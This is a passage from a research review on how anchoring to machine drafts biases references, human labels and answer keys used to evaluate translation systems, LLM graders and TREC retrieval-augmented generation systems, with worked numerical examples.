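Professional translators ranked the two rule-based systems highest and statistical B last. Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking produced with each reference matches theirs, from 1 for an identical order to -1 for the reverse. It is 1 when the reference is the edited output of rule-based A, the best system, and -0.67 when it is the edited output of statistical B. Popović and colleagues therefore recommend editing the output of a good system, preferably one that isn't being compared. However, the perfect score is weaker support for this advice than it appears, because the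 reference favoured a system that was already the best. A developer who knew which system was best before choosing the reference would also have little need for the test.

The independent translation did poorly here, with a tau of 0. But when Popović and colleagues replaced BLEU with a measure that compares sequences of letters instead of words, scoring against that same translation put all four systems in the right order. A reference that is independent of every system can still give unreliable results if the measure is crude.

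Using edited versions of several systems' output together as references spreads the bias across those systems. In *Extending the MuST-C Corpus for a Comparative Evaluation of Speech Translation Technology*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2021) had professionals edit the output of the two systems they were comparing, one that transcribes speech before translating it and one that translates it directly. This should be fair to those two systems, but a system whose output had not been edited would be at a disadvantage. In Popović and colleagues' data, statistical A scored 44.9 when all four edited versions served as references and 34.8 when its own was left out. The other three systems lost at most 1.3 points, so statistical A fell behind statistical B, which the translators had ranked below it.

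Edited translations keep visible traces of the machine's output. Popović and colleagues measured how much of one version would have to change to turn it into another. Edited versions from two systems of the same type differed by about 35%, and those from systems of different types by about 42%. The independent translation differed from all of them by about 70%. The edited versions therefore shared a good deal that the independent translation lacked, much as the parsers' references shared a bias. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) reports that a model trained on edited translations also became more likely to produce the machine's original drafts, which it had not been trained on. This is weaker evidence of a trace, because training on any good translation of a sentence may make similar translations more likely.

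### When the reference comes from an older system

Companies replace their translation systems faster than they can pay for new edits, so they may judge a new model by corrections of an old one. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, examined 24,220 English passages that an older system at Amazon had translated into Hindi and people had then edited. The edited text was closer to the old system's draft in 55.3% of cases, closer to a newer model's translation in 23.7%, and equally close to both in the rest. Part of this difference might exist even if the editors had translated from scratch, since the old system's style could have been closer to theirs.

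Dhaipule and colleagues then trained the newer model on these edits in several ways. Training it to imitate the edits raised its BLEU score against edited references from 37.4 to 45.8, but the share of passages that passed all seven of an automated grader's quality checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Their proposed method uses the edits as evidence of what to avoid rather than as text to copy. It raised the grader's pass rate by 14.9 percentage points, and professional translators who checked a sample of 2,000 passages found a gain of 13.8 points. The model trained this way had a BLEU score of 36.4, which was below its score before training and the lowest of the model's eight versions. It also ranked last on two other reference-based measures.

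The translators rated only the proposed method and the untrained model, so the only evidence that imitation did poorly comes from the grader. They also found slightly more accuracy errors after training. Even so, they clearly preferred one version overall, while the edited references favoured the other. Anchoring may not fully explain this, because many references used formal Hindi words where the company's style guide requires everyday ones borrowed from English. A translator starting from scratch might have chosen the formal words too.

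Some projects replace the human editor with a language model. *In the Blind* (2026), for instance, instructs a model to act as an expert post-editor and produce a reference translation. Such a reference might favour the model that did the editing as well as the drafts it worked from.

### Reference answers for automated graders

Automated graders are often given a reference answer too, along with the question and the answer to be graded. *REBEAL* (2026), which studies references in the evaluation of translations, cites evidence that language models used as evaluators rely too heavily on the reference and make little use of the source text. If this also holds for other tasks, anything that remains of a machine's draft in a corrected reference could affect the grades.

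A good reference can help a great deal. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4's reference answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. They found 15 wrong or inconsistent and corrected them by hand. One gave the area of a triangle as 0. The corrected version keeps GPT-4's explanation almost word for word but fixes the arithmetic and gives the area as 3. They also had experts write 160 business and finance questions, with reference answers, entirely by hand.

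When GPT-4o graded answers to questions it had got wrong, its agreement with human graders was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with a reference it had written and 0.67 with a human one. The 0.67 figure may be somewhat too high because the human graders had seen the same references, though this probably matters little for questions with one correct answer.

Krumdick and colleagues show that correct references are better than a model's own. Their human references are corrected GPT-4 answers for some questions and answers that experts wrote from scratch for others, so the comparison leaves open whether an edited reference favours the model that drafted it. It's hard to see how one could for the triangle question, where any answer of 3 is right however it is explained, but it could for an open-ended question. Suppose a model drafts a reference that lists five risks of a merger, and an expert corrects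 two of them. A rival that names five other, equally serious risks may lose marks, while the model that wrote the draft is likely to name much the same risks again.

The grader's instructions could make this worse. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tells the grader to decide which of two outputs "demonstrates closer similarity to the reference". That is sensible if the reference is simply a good answer, but if the reference is a corrected draft, it also rewards an output for sharing whatever the reference kept from that draft.

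Graders don't always follow the reference, however. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with plausible wrong ones and told 13 language models to grade strictly by the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 99.1% to 77.1% after the swap. A common failure across the models was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. When the replacement matched a grader's own mistaken belief, the grader followed it about as reliably as the original.

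This suggests a problem for edited references when the drafter and the grader are related models. If both models make the same error, the grader is likely to accept it when the editor misses it, and may disregard the correction when the editor fixes it. Newer models may be much less prone to this, since GPT-5's accuracy in the same test fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

### Does it matter if the grader is a relative?

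*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that graders favour models trained on text from a related model. The related model can be the grader itself, one it descends from or that descends from it, or another in the same family. Text can evidently carry traits of the model that wrote it, which a related grader rewards. A reference made by editing a model's output might carry those traits too, but the experiments tested training data rather than references.

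Several recent checks found little favouritism toward a grader's own model family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often a grader preferred its own family's output with how often other graders preferred it. The differences were small, and the Qwen grader preferred its own family's output 2.78 percentage points less often than the others did. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a GPT and a Gemini grader each gave their own family slightly higher marks on one measure, but the ranking stayed the same. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) replaced a GPT grader with a Claude one, and the five systems tested kept the same order. The GPT grader gave Claude's answers a larger lead over GPT's than the Claude grader did.

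These results are reassuring about the choice of grader, but replacing the grader can't reveal a biased reference. If both graders compare the answers with the same text, both can favour the system that drafted it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Detecting the bias requires changing the reference while keeping the same grader, as Berzak and colleagues did with their parsers.

No published study appears to have tested this for reference answers. A test would require experts to write answers to a set of questions from scratch, other experts to edit two models' drafts for the same questions, and a grader to score both models against all three references. Until then, the case against edited reference answers rests on analogy with parsing and translation. The analogy is probably strongest for long, open-ended answers and weakest for questions with a single short answer. The closest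 evidence comes from the evaluation of search-based systems, where experts have edited machine-written lists of the facts a good answer should contain.

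## How does anchoring distort the measured accuracy of an automated grader?

An automated grader's accuracy is usually measured against human labels. If the labellers saw the grader's verdicts before labelling, their labels favour the grader, just as a corrected parse favours the parser that drafted it. This matters because developers use the measured accuracy to decide whether to trust the grader's verdicts on thousands of outputs that nobody will read.

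### How developers validate a grader

Developers usually report how often the grader agrees with people on a sample of outputs. For example, in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people labelled 30 responses each, so that each of 90 responses had labels from two people. The grader gave the same label as a person in 86.7% of comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The kappa between people was within 0.05 of that, so the grader agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

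This reasoning works only if the people judged independently. In *The Culture Within* (2026), which tests whether models' responses fit documented cultural norms, the annotators saw everything the two graders saw, but not the graders' labels. They agreed with the graders on about 86% of responses. They labelled 59% of responses as fitting the norm, compared with about 49% for the graders, so the graders were too strict by the annotators' standards. If the annotators had seen the graders' labels, they would probably have moved toward them, and the difference would have looked smaller.

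Independent labels can also show when poor agreement comes from the task rather than the grader. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labeled 320 responses, and a second labeled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the grader's. On the most difficult distinction, the grader's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, and the two experts' kappa with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.54.

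### A worse grader can overtake a better one

In a hypothetical example, two graders, G and R, mark the same 1,000 outputs as correct or incorrect. For now, labels from people who worked alone serve as the truth. Measured against those labels, G is right on 800 outputs and R on 850, and their errors are unrelated.

Now suppose the reviewers see G's marks first and have an adoption rate of 0.5. This is about the rate for the experts who assigned topics, and lower than the rate Schroeder and colleagues found for majorities of crowd workers. The reviewers would have disagreed with G on 200 outputs if they hadn't seen its marks, but they now adopt G's mark on 100 of these.

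| Outputs | Number | Labels that change | Effect on G's score | Effect on R's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders right | 680 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only G right | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only R right | 170 | 85 | +85 | −85 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 15 | +15 | +15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 800 → 900 | 850 → 780 |

Measured against the reviewed labels, G's accuracy is now 90% and R's is 78%, so R, the better grader, appears to be 12 points worse. This wrong result also looks more statistically certain than the right one. Of the 290 outputs on which the graders give different marks, the independent labels match R on 170 and G on 120, a difference of about three standard errors. The reviewed labels match G on 205 and R on 85, a difference of about seven standard errors.

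Let c be the share of outputs that only G marks correctly and d the share that only R marks correctly. Then

G's measured lead over R = c − d + 2rd.

The factor of 2 arises because each time a reviewer adopts an error that only G made, G gains a match and R loses one. Errors that both graders made cancel out, since adopting them helps both equally. G overtakes R in measured accuracy once r exceeds (d − c) / 2d, which here is 0.05 / 0.34, or about 0.15. Every adoption rate calculated so far for people reviewing a language model's labels is higher, except the rough estimate for two annotators of Polish texts. If reviewers accepted all of G's labels, G's measured accuracy would be 100% and R's would be 71%, the rate at which R agrees with G.

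A grader related to G scores higher, but only because it shares G's errors. Suppose R is now a revised version of G that fixes 50 of its 200 errors and adds none, leaving 150 errors that both graders make. The reviewers adopt 75 of the shared errors, which raises R's score, and 25 of the errors R has fixed, which lowers it. R's measured accuracy is (850 + 75 − 25) / 1,000, or 90%, the same as G's. At an adoption rate of 0.5, a revision that only fixes errors will show no gain on these labels, and at a higher rate it will score lower than G.

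### What the example assumes

The example applies a single adoption rate to all of G's errors, although reviewers may notice some kinds more easily than others. The comparison between G and R depends only on the rate for errors that G alone makes. If reviewers adopt 20% of those and 80% of the errors G shares with R, G's measured accuracy is 85.8% and R's is 84%, so the order still reverses. The example also has only two possible labels, so two graders that are both wrong must agree. With more labels, they could be wrong in different ways, and R would then gain less from the errors that reviewers adopt.

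Treating the independent labels as the truth is a larger simplification. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite agreement rates of only 66% and 63% among human annotators in two well-known comparisons of chatbot answers. When they applied their consistency test to people, about a third of the verdicts on complex tasks were inconsistent. They therefore propose testing graders without human labels, by checking whether a grader's preference stays the same when the order of the answers changes and whether its preferences form a coherent ranking. Anchored reviewers can't affect this test, but a grader that always prefers the longer answer could pass it perfectly, so it can't replace a check against human judgement.

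When human labels contain errors, seeing G's marks can improve them. Suppose people working alone label 90% of outputs correctly, and their errors are unrelated to either grader's. If they adopted G's mark only when G was right and they would have been wrong, the reviewed labels would be 98% accurate, though no real reviewer is this discerning.

| | G measures | R measures | R's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
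| Against the truth | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Against independent labels | 74% | 78% | 4 points |
| Against reviewed labels | 82% | 83.6% | 1.6 points |

The reviewed labels give a better estimate of each grader's accuracy but a worse estimate of the difference in accuracy between G and R. Reviewers corrected their own mistakes only where G was right, so R is still marked wrong on outputs where it was right and both G and the reviewer were wrong.

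### Statistical correction does not remove the problem

Developers often want to know how many of a system's outputs are good, and the grader's own pass rate may be too high or too low. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine many cheap machine predictions with a few trusted labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to graders. For pass or fail marks, the estimate is

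corrected pass rate = grader's pass rate on all outputs − (grader's pass rate on the labelled sample − people's pass rate on that sample).

As an illustration, let G pass 70% of outputs where people working alone would pass 60%. The labelled sample shows that G is 10 points too lenient, and subtracting this from 70% gives 60%. If the people saw G's marks and had an adoption rate of 0.5, they would pass 65%. G then seems only 5 points too lenient, and the corrected estimate is 65%. In general,

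remaining bias = r × (grader's pass rate − people's independent pass rate).

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) correctly notes that the estimate remains unbiased even when the grader is biased. But the human labels define what is being estimated, so this guarantee doesn't cover bias in the labels themselves.

A larger sample makes the problem worse. The table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formula to the example. It assumes that G has marked 10,000 other outputs, and that its 20% disagreement with people consists of 15% of outputs that it passes and they would fail, and 5% that it fails and they would pass.

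| Labels | Sample size | Average estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 60% | ±6.1 points |
| Reviewed | 200 | 65% | ±4.4 points |
| Independent | 1,000 | 60% | ±2.8 points |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 65% | ±2.1 points |

The reviewed labels give narrower confidence intervals because they agree more with G. With 200 reviewed labels, the 95% confidence interval would contain the right answer about 40% of the time, and with 1,000, less than 1% of the time.

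The formula for the remaining bias assumes that reviewers adopt G's passes and fails at the same rate. If they adopted 70% of the passes they would have failed but only 10% of the fails they would have passed, their pass rate would be 60 + 10.5 − 0.5 = 70%. This equals G's rate, so the correction would have no effect. If instead G's two kinds of disagreement were equally common and reviewers adopted both at the same rate, the pass rate would be unbiased however strongly they anchored, but G's measured accuracy would still be too high.

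PPI++, a refined version of the method, adjusts the weight given to the grader's marks. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it beats using the human labels alone only if the grader's marks correlate with them strongly enough. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This is about 0.28 for 15 labels, the minimum that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets for its evaluation software. A grader that tosses a coin has no correlation with independent labels. But if reviewers adopt half of its marks, and passes and fails are equally common, its correlation with their labels is 0.5, so PPI++ would give weight to a worthless grader. Lowering the weight wouldn't remove the bias either, because at a weight of zero the estimate is the reviewers' own biased pass rate of 65%.

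### Reusing a correction on another system

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, starts from two properties of the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails. The corrected pass rate is

(grader's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, G's sensitivity is 0.92 and its specificity is 0.63 when measured against independent labels, but 0.96 and 0.79 when measured against reviewed ones. Applying the reviewed figures to the same system again gives 65% instead of 60%.

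Developers may reuse these figures for another system to save labelling costs. Suppose G passes 50% of a second system's outputs and has the same true sensitivity and specificity there. The corrected pass rate is 23% using the independent figures and 38% using the reviewed ones, so the error grows from 5 points to 15.

Reusing one correction across models is risky even with perfect labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a grader can be much better at marking one model's answers than another's. The paper measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 when grading Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 when grading Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, a shared correction gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler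 recommends checking that J is high and similar across models before trusting corrected results.

Anchored labels would make a bad case look safer, because the grader would look much better and the difference between the models would shrink. If passes and fails are equally common and the grader errs equally in both directions, an adoption rate of 0.5 would raise 0.18 to 0.59 and 0.53 to 0.76, halving the difference.

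Some methods combine several imperfect labels instead of relying on trusted ones. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) requires the labels to be independent given the true label and other recorded information. If the reviewers all saw the grader's mark, their labels violate this condition unless the recorded information includes that mark. Including it might help, but the mark could then no longer serve as one of the independent labels.

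### Why agreement between reviewers proves little

Reviewers who accept every mark agree with each other perfectly, like the two nurses. Partial acceptance can also make agreement look convincing.

Suppose two reviewers would toss a coin for every output if left alone, with passes and fails equally common. If they see G's marks and have an adoption rate of 0.8, each matches G on 90% of outputs, so they match each other on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Their kappa is 0.64, which is "substantial" agreement by the convention *EUDAIMONIA* uses, although neither has contributed any judgement. G also agrees with each reviewer (90%) more than they agree with each other (82%), so it looks better than a person by the usual standard of comparing a grader with human agreement.

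Anchoring can raise or lower agreement between reviewers. Two reviewers who would agree on nearly everything when working alone may agree less after seeing the grader's grades if each adopts a different half of its errors. The change in agreement therefore doesn't measure how strongly they anchored.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial way to separate human judgement from a shared machine answer. It deals with crowd workers who secretly copy from a language model. Among questions to which the model gave the same answer, the method measures how much more often two workers agree on the same question than on different ones. The two coin-tossing reviewers would score zero on average because, among the outputs that G passed, each passes 90% and they agree no more often on the same output than on two different ones.

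In tests on two sets of subjective labels, people's answers still agreed with one another after this adjustment, and they agreed more than repeated answers from a model did. The method can therefore detect workers who copy some answers and think about others. But it is less reliable when workers form their own opinion and then combine it with the model's, which is close to what an anchored reviewer does.

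### Tests for replacing people with a model

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a formal way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others, with ties counting for both. The model beats a person if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin that reflects how much cheaper the model is. The recommended margin is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

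*Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), which uses the test, states that the annotators must first label the items independently. For another illustration of why, suppose there are two possible labels, three crowd workers are each right on 90% of items when working alone, and a model is right on 70%, with all errors unrelated.

| | Model does at least as well | Person does at least as well | Result with a margin of 0.1 |
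|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | 78% | 94% | Fails, since 78 is less than 84 |
| Reviewed labels, adoption rate 0.5 | 97% | 93% | Passes |

With 100 items, the model would typically beat all three reviewers easily, even though each of them would be far more accurate alone. Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model gets a perfect score if its label always matches the majority's. The labels will always match if the reviewers accept every suggestion.

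*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much the agreement changes. By default, the model passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed with a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. The test seems to work well when the labels are sound. On images with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 configurations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

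Reviewed labels would also mislead this version of the test. In the example with three crowd workers, people working alone agree with each other on 82% of items and with the model on 66%, so including the model's label lowers agreement. After reviewing the model's labels, they agree with each other on 79% and with the model on 83%, so including its label raises agreement. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the model limits any test based on human labels. In their simulations, worse models still rarely passed when such a bias was present. Anchoring is probably a harder case because reviewers copy the specific errors of the model being tested.

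*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alternative annotator test to student answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 scoring criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. That count overstates how easily a model can replace an examiner, since the researchers tried about 56 combinations per criterion and only 42% of all combinations passed. If an exam board repeated the test with examiners who had seen a model's scores, it could learn little from the pass rate about whether the model could mark alone.

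### When corrections go back into the grader

Many developers also use reviewed labels to improve the grader, by training it on them or adding them to its prompt as examples. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that anchored corrections contaminate the signal meant to correct the grader. Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the errors then compound.

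Neither work measures this, and compounding isn't inevitable. G makes 200 errors on 1,000 outputs, and its reviewers correct half of them. If G learned perfectly from the reviewed labels, its error rate on new outputs would fall from 20% to 10%, and to 5% after another round. Anchoring would slow the improvement but not stop it, as long as reviewers were equally likely to notice each error.

More likely, some errors persuade reviewers every time. Suppose reviewers always catch half of G's errors and always accept the other half, such as its wrong marks on confident answers that cite a nonexistent study. After one round of training, G is right on 90% of outputs. The reviewers now accept every mark, so G's measured accuracy is 100%, and further rounds of the same review would produce no corrections for it to learn from.

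The choice of labels for retraining the grader also matters. Corrections to pass or fail marks are probably the labels least affected by anchoring, because the reviewer rejected the grader's suggestion. Any grader errors that the reviewer adopted are among the approved marks. With scores on a scale, however, even a correction can be anchored. A reviewer who would have given an essay 5 out of 10 might lower the grader's 9 only to 7, and retraining on that correction would push the grader towards 7 instead of 5.

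Feedback can also prevent a developer from replacing a poor grader. Reviewed labels can hide an improvement completely, as in the example of G and its revised version. A developer who uses such labels to choose between versions may keep the old one and go on collecting labels anchored to its marks.

The systems a grader evaluates can also use its verdicts. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) tested this with Umbrela, an automated grader that labels how relevant a document is to a search. They used Umbrela to reorder the results of systems from a 2024 research competition, and the reordered results were better according to human labels.

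But Umbrela's labels no longer gave a fair measure of the systems once the results were reordered. They disagreed with the human labels about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human labels. If assessors had produced the human labels by correcting Umbrela's, the measured gap would probably have been smaller.

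## What happens when experts edit a machine-written answer key?

In the competition where Dietz and colleagues tested Umbrela, experts also edited answer keys that a language model had drafted. The competition is part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since the early 1990s to compare search systems. The 2024 edition had a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. The organisers took 301 questions from Bing's search logs. Systems searched 113 million passages and could write up to 400 words on each question.

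### How the track scores an answer

Such answers have no single correct wording, so the track scores them by the facts they contain. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the method, which dates from 2003. An assessor lists short facts that a good answer should contain, called nuggets, and marks each as "vital" or merely "okay". This list is the answer key. The assessor then reads every answer and assigns the nuggets, which means deciding whether the answer supports each one fully, partly or not at all. The main score is

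score = vital nuggets that the answer fully supports / all vital nuggets.

In the automatic version, OpenAI's GPT-4o does all of this. It reads the relevant passages in batches, updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, then marks their importance and keeps the top 20. In a separate step, it assigns them to the answers.

One topic was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". GPT-4o's nuggets included four vital ones: the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, waged wars to capture more, exchanged slaves for firearms, and were crucial to the scale of the trade. In a sample answer, GPT-4o found full support for the first and last, partial support for the firearms and none for the wars. If these four were the only vital nuggets, the answer would score 2/4, or 0.5. The verdict on firearms is debatable because the answer, which *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC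 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) prints in full, mentions that the rulers received guns.

The key that a NIST assessor edited for this topic also lists the sale of slaves as a vital nugget. But it separately lists the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors, all marked "okay". The sample answer mentions none of these, which does not lower its main score.

### Editing a draft or starting from scratch

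For each of 36 topics, NIST's assessors edited a draft list of 30 nuggets from GPT-4o. The draft carried no importance labels, and the assessors could add, delete or combine nuggets while consulting the relevant passages. For 20 other topics, they wrote the key themselves from the passages. In both cases, the assessor who made the key also assigned its nuggets to the answers, without seeing any model output at that stage.

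Pradeep and colleagues used these results to rank 45 systems and compared the rankings with fully automatic ones, for which GPT-4o also chose the relevant passages.

| How assessors made the key | Topics | Time per topic | Average number of nuggets | Rank correlation with the automatic ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a draft | 36 | about 1 hour | 14.1 | 0.887 |
| Edited a draft (subset) | 20 | | | 0.826 |
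| Wrote it from scratch | 20 | about 2.5 hours | 13.7 | 0.727 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, so if there are no ties, two rankings disagree on a share (1 − tau) / 2 of all pairs of systems. That share is about 6% for the edited keys, 9% for the 20-topic subset and 14% for the keys written from scratch. The automatic process therefore looks more reliable when assessors made their key by editing its draft. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have anchored the assessors, so that keys written from scratch "look different".

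### Is anchoring the cause?

The edited keys contain traces of the drafts. The one for the African topic includes "African rulers' cooperation enabled large-scale slave trade", and GPT-4o produced the same sentence from the passages that NIST had judged relevant. Another nugget in the edited key, "African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts", appears word for word in the fully automatic list. A person starting from the passages might well have listed these facts, but would be unlikely to word them identically.

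The average lengths suggest the same thing. Edited nuggets averaged 7.0 tokens (words or parts of words), close to the 6.8 of GPT-4o's nuggets on the same topics. Nuggets written from scratch averaged 8.5, compared with 7.2 for GPT-4o's on those topics. But scores depend on which facts the key contains, and assessors could have kept the model's wording while choosing the facts themselves.

Pradeep and colleagues argue that the time assessors spent editing shows they were not just "rubber stamping" the drafts. The assessors also cut or merged more than half of the 30 nuggets, ending with about as many nuggets as assessors who started from scratch. They clearly did more than approve the drafts, but careful work can still be anchored. The crowd workers who labelled quotes about vaccines spent longer on each quote when they had suggestions, yet their labels still moved toward those suggestions.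 An assessor who spends an hour cutting and rewording 30 facts may spend little of that time looking for missing ones.

The comparison of rankings is weak evidence in either direction. More than a third of the drop from 0.887 to 0.727 disappears when both conditions have 20 topics. The remaining gap of 0.10 could be due to chance or to the different topics in the two conditions. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) show how much chance can matter in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They ranked the track's search systems on 100 random draws of 18 topics from 27, and the correlation between the automatic and human rankings varied by about 0.06 in each direction. Those draws shared many topics, so two separate sets of 20 would probably differ more.

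Pradeep and colleagues also found that the drafts did not noticeably raise agreement between GPT-4o and the assessors on assigning nuggets. Both found full support, or both found none, in 71% of cases with edited keys and 76% with keys written from scratch. These figures are little evidence for or against anchoring in the keys, however, because the draft could influence whether assessors included the sale of debtors in the key, but not whether they judged that an answer mentioned it.

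A clearer sign of anchoring comes from another part of the track, where assessors judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence in an answer. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report that the assessors' labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases when they worked alone and 72% when they saw its label. The adoption rate is (0.72 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.36, similar to the rates for experts in earlier experiments. The topics also differed between the two sets, but GPT-4o used the "no support" label about equally often in both (18% and 19%). The assessors used it in 35% of cases when they worked alone and 31% when they saw GPT-4o's label, so they apparently became more lenient.

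Some of this movement may have improved the labels. In a study of the disagreements, another person re-judged 537 of the pairs, and the new labels agreed better with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.27) than with the first assessor's (0.07). Both figures are low, though. Even if GPT-4o was right more often, labels that assessors gave after seeing its answer can't be used to measure how often it was right.

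### Agreement on single topics is much lower

Rankings that average over many topics hide a good deal of disagreement between automatic and human scores. Pradeep and colleagues calculated the correlation for each topic separately and found a mean of only 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the type of key and score. This means that on a typical topic, the two sets of scores put roughly a quarter to a third of system pairs in opposite orders. These errors largely cancel out when a system's score is an average over 20 or 36 topics. Pradeep and colleagues consider the automatic method inadequate for finding out what is wrong with individual answers.

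Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of facts. With the edited keys, the mean correlation on single topics was 0.49 for the fully automatic process and 0.66 when GPT-4o only assigned the nuggets, which is a reason to let people choose the facts. However, the assessors chose the facts in the edited keys from GPT-4o's draft, so 0.49 may overstate how well GPT-4o chooses facts.

The published correlations also can't show whether edited keys favour systems built on GPT-4o. References made by editing a system's output showed this kind of bias in parsing and translation. Testing for it here would require scoring the same answers with both an edited key and one written from scratch, but the track made only one human key per topic.

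### What editing added to the relevance labels

Someone had to decide which passages were relevant before anyone could write a key. Upadhyay and colleagues compared four methods of doing this, using a scale from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). In the fully automatic method, Umbrela, which runs on GPT-4o, labelled every passage. In the second, NIST's assessors labelled every passage without help. In the third, they labelled only the passages that Umbrela had graded above 0. In the fourth, they labelled this smaller set but could see Umbrela's grades. Each of the three human methods was used on a different set of topics.

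The table shows how closely Umbrela's labels and each set of human labels agreed on how to rank 77 entries from 19 teams. The ranking score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a system for placing relevant passages near the top, here among the first 20.

| What the assessors labelled | Topics | Correlation of overall rankings | Mean correlation on single topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
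| Passages Umbrela kept, without seeing its grades | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Passages Umbrela kept, with its grades in view | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

Agreement on single topics is highest when the assessors could see the grades, which Upadhyay and colleagues describe as an anchor. The second row is a useful control because those assessors worked with a similarly reduced set of passages but didn't see the grades. The correlation is 0.10 higher in the third row than in the second, although different topics may account for some of the difference.

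The overall rankings show no such effect, and agreement is, if anything, slightly lower in the third row. Anchoring can evidently change labels on single topics without visibly changing a ranking that averages over 30 of them. The gap between the two kinds of nugget key is therefore harder to interpret, because it is a gap between overall rankings.

The assessors changed some of the grades, lowering 182 passages from 3 to 2 and raising 75 from 1 to 3. Of the passages they saw, they marked 24% as not relevant, compared with 28% for assessors who couldn't see the grades.

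Upadhyay and colleagues nevertheless concluded that having people edit the labels brought no obvious benefit. Filtering cut the passages to read by about 40%, but assessors still had nearly 200 per topic. Despite this work, the edited labels did not seem to reproduce the fully human ranking better than Umbrela's own labels did.

That comparison puts the edited labels at a disadvantage. Umbrela's ranking and the human ranking came from the same 27 topics, but the ranking from edited labels came from 30 other topics. Systems that do well on one set of topics may do worse on another, so even perfect labels for the second set would not reproduce the first ranking exactly. The edited labels did about as well anyway, which suggests they might have done better on the same 27 topics.

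Anchoring could also explain the lack of benefit. If assessors stay close to the grades they see, their corrections can't improve the labels much, even if they would have produced better labels alone. In that case, the way the track arranged the review wasted the expense, and the result doesn't show that human judgement adds nothing. Upadhyay and colleagues also note that they had no second set of human labels for the same topics, so nobody knows how closely two assessors would have agreed.

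### When a system contains its own grader

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, report the same test as Dietz and colleagues, in which sorting each system's passages by Umbrela's grades inflated the system's score when Umbrela's labels were also used for scoring. A list sorted by a set of labels is almost certain to score high against those labels, and it can score below 1 only if the system failed to find some relevant passages.

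The rankings agreed least among the top five systems, where the correlation between Umbrela's ranking and the human one was −0.40 after sorting, so the two disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Circularity explains only part of the disagreement near the top. Among the top 20, the correlation was only 0.51 before sorting, and sorting lowered it to 0.44. Systems of similar quality are hard to rank with only 27 topics, whoever provides the labels.

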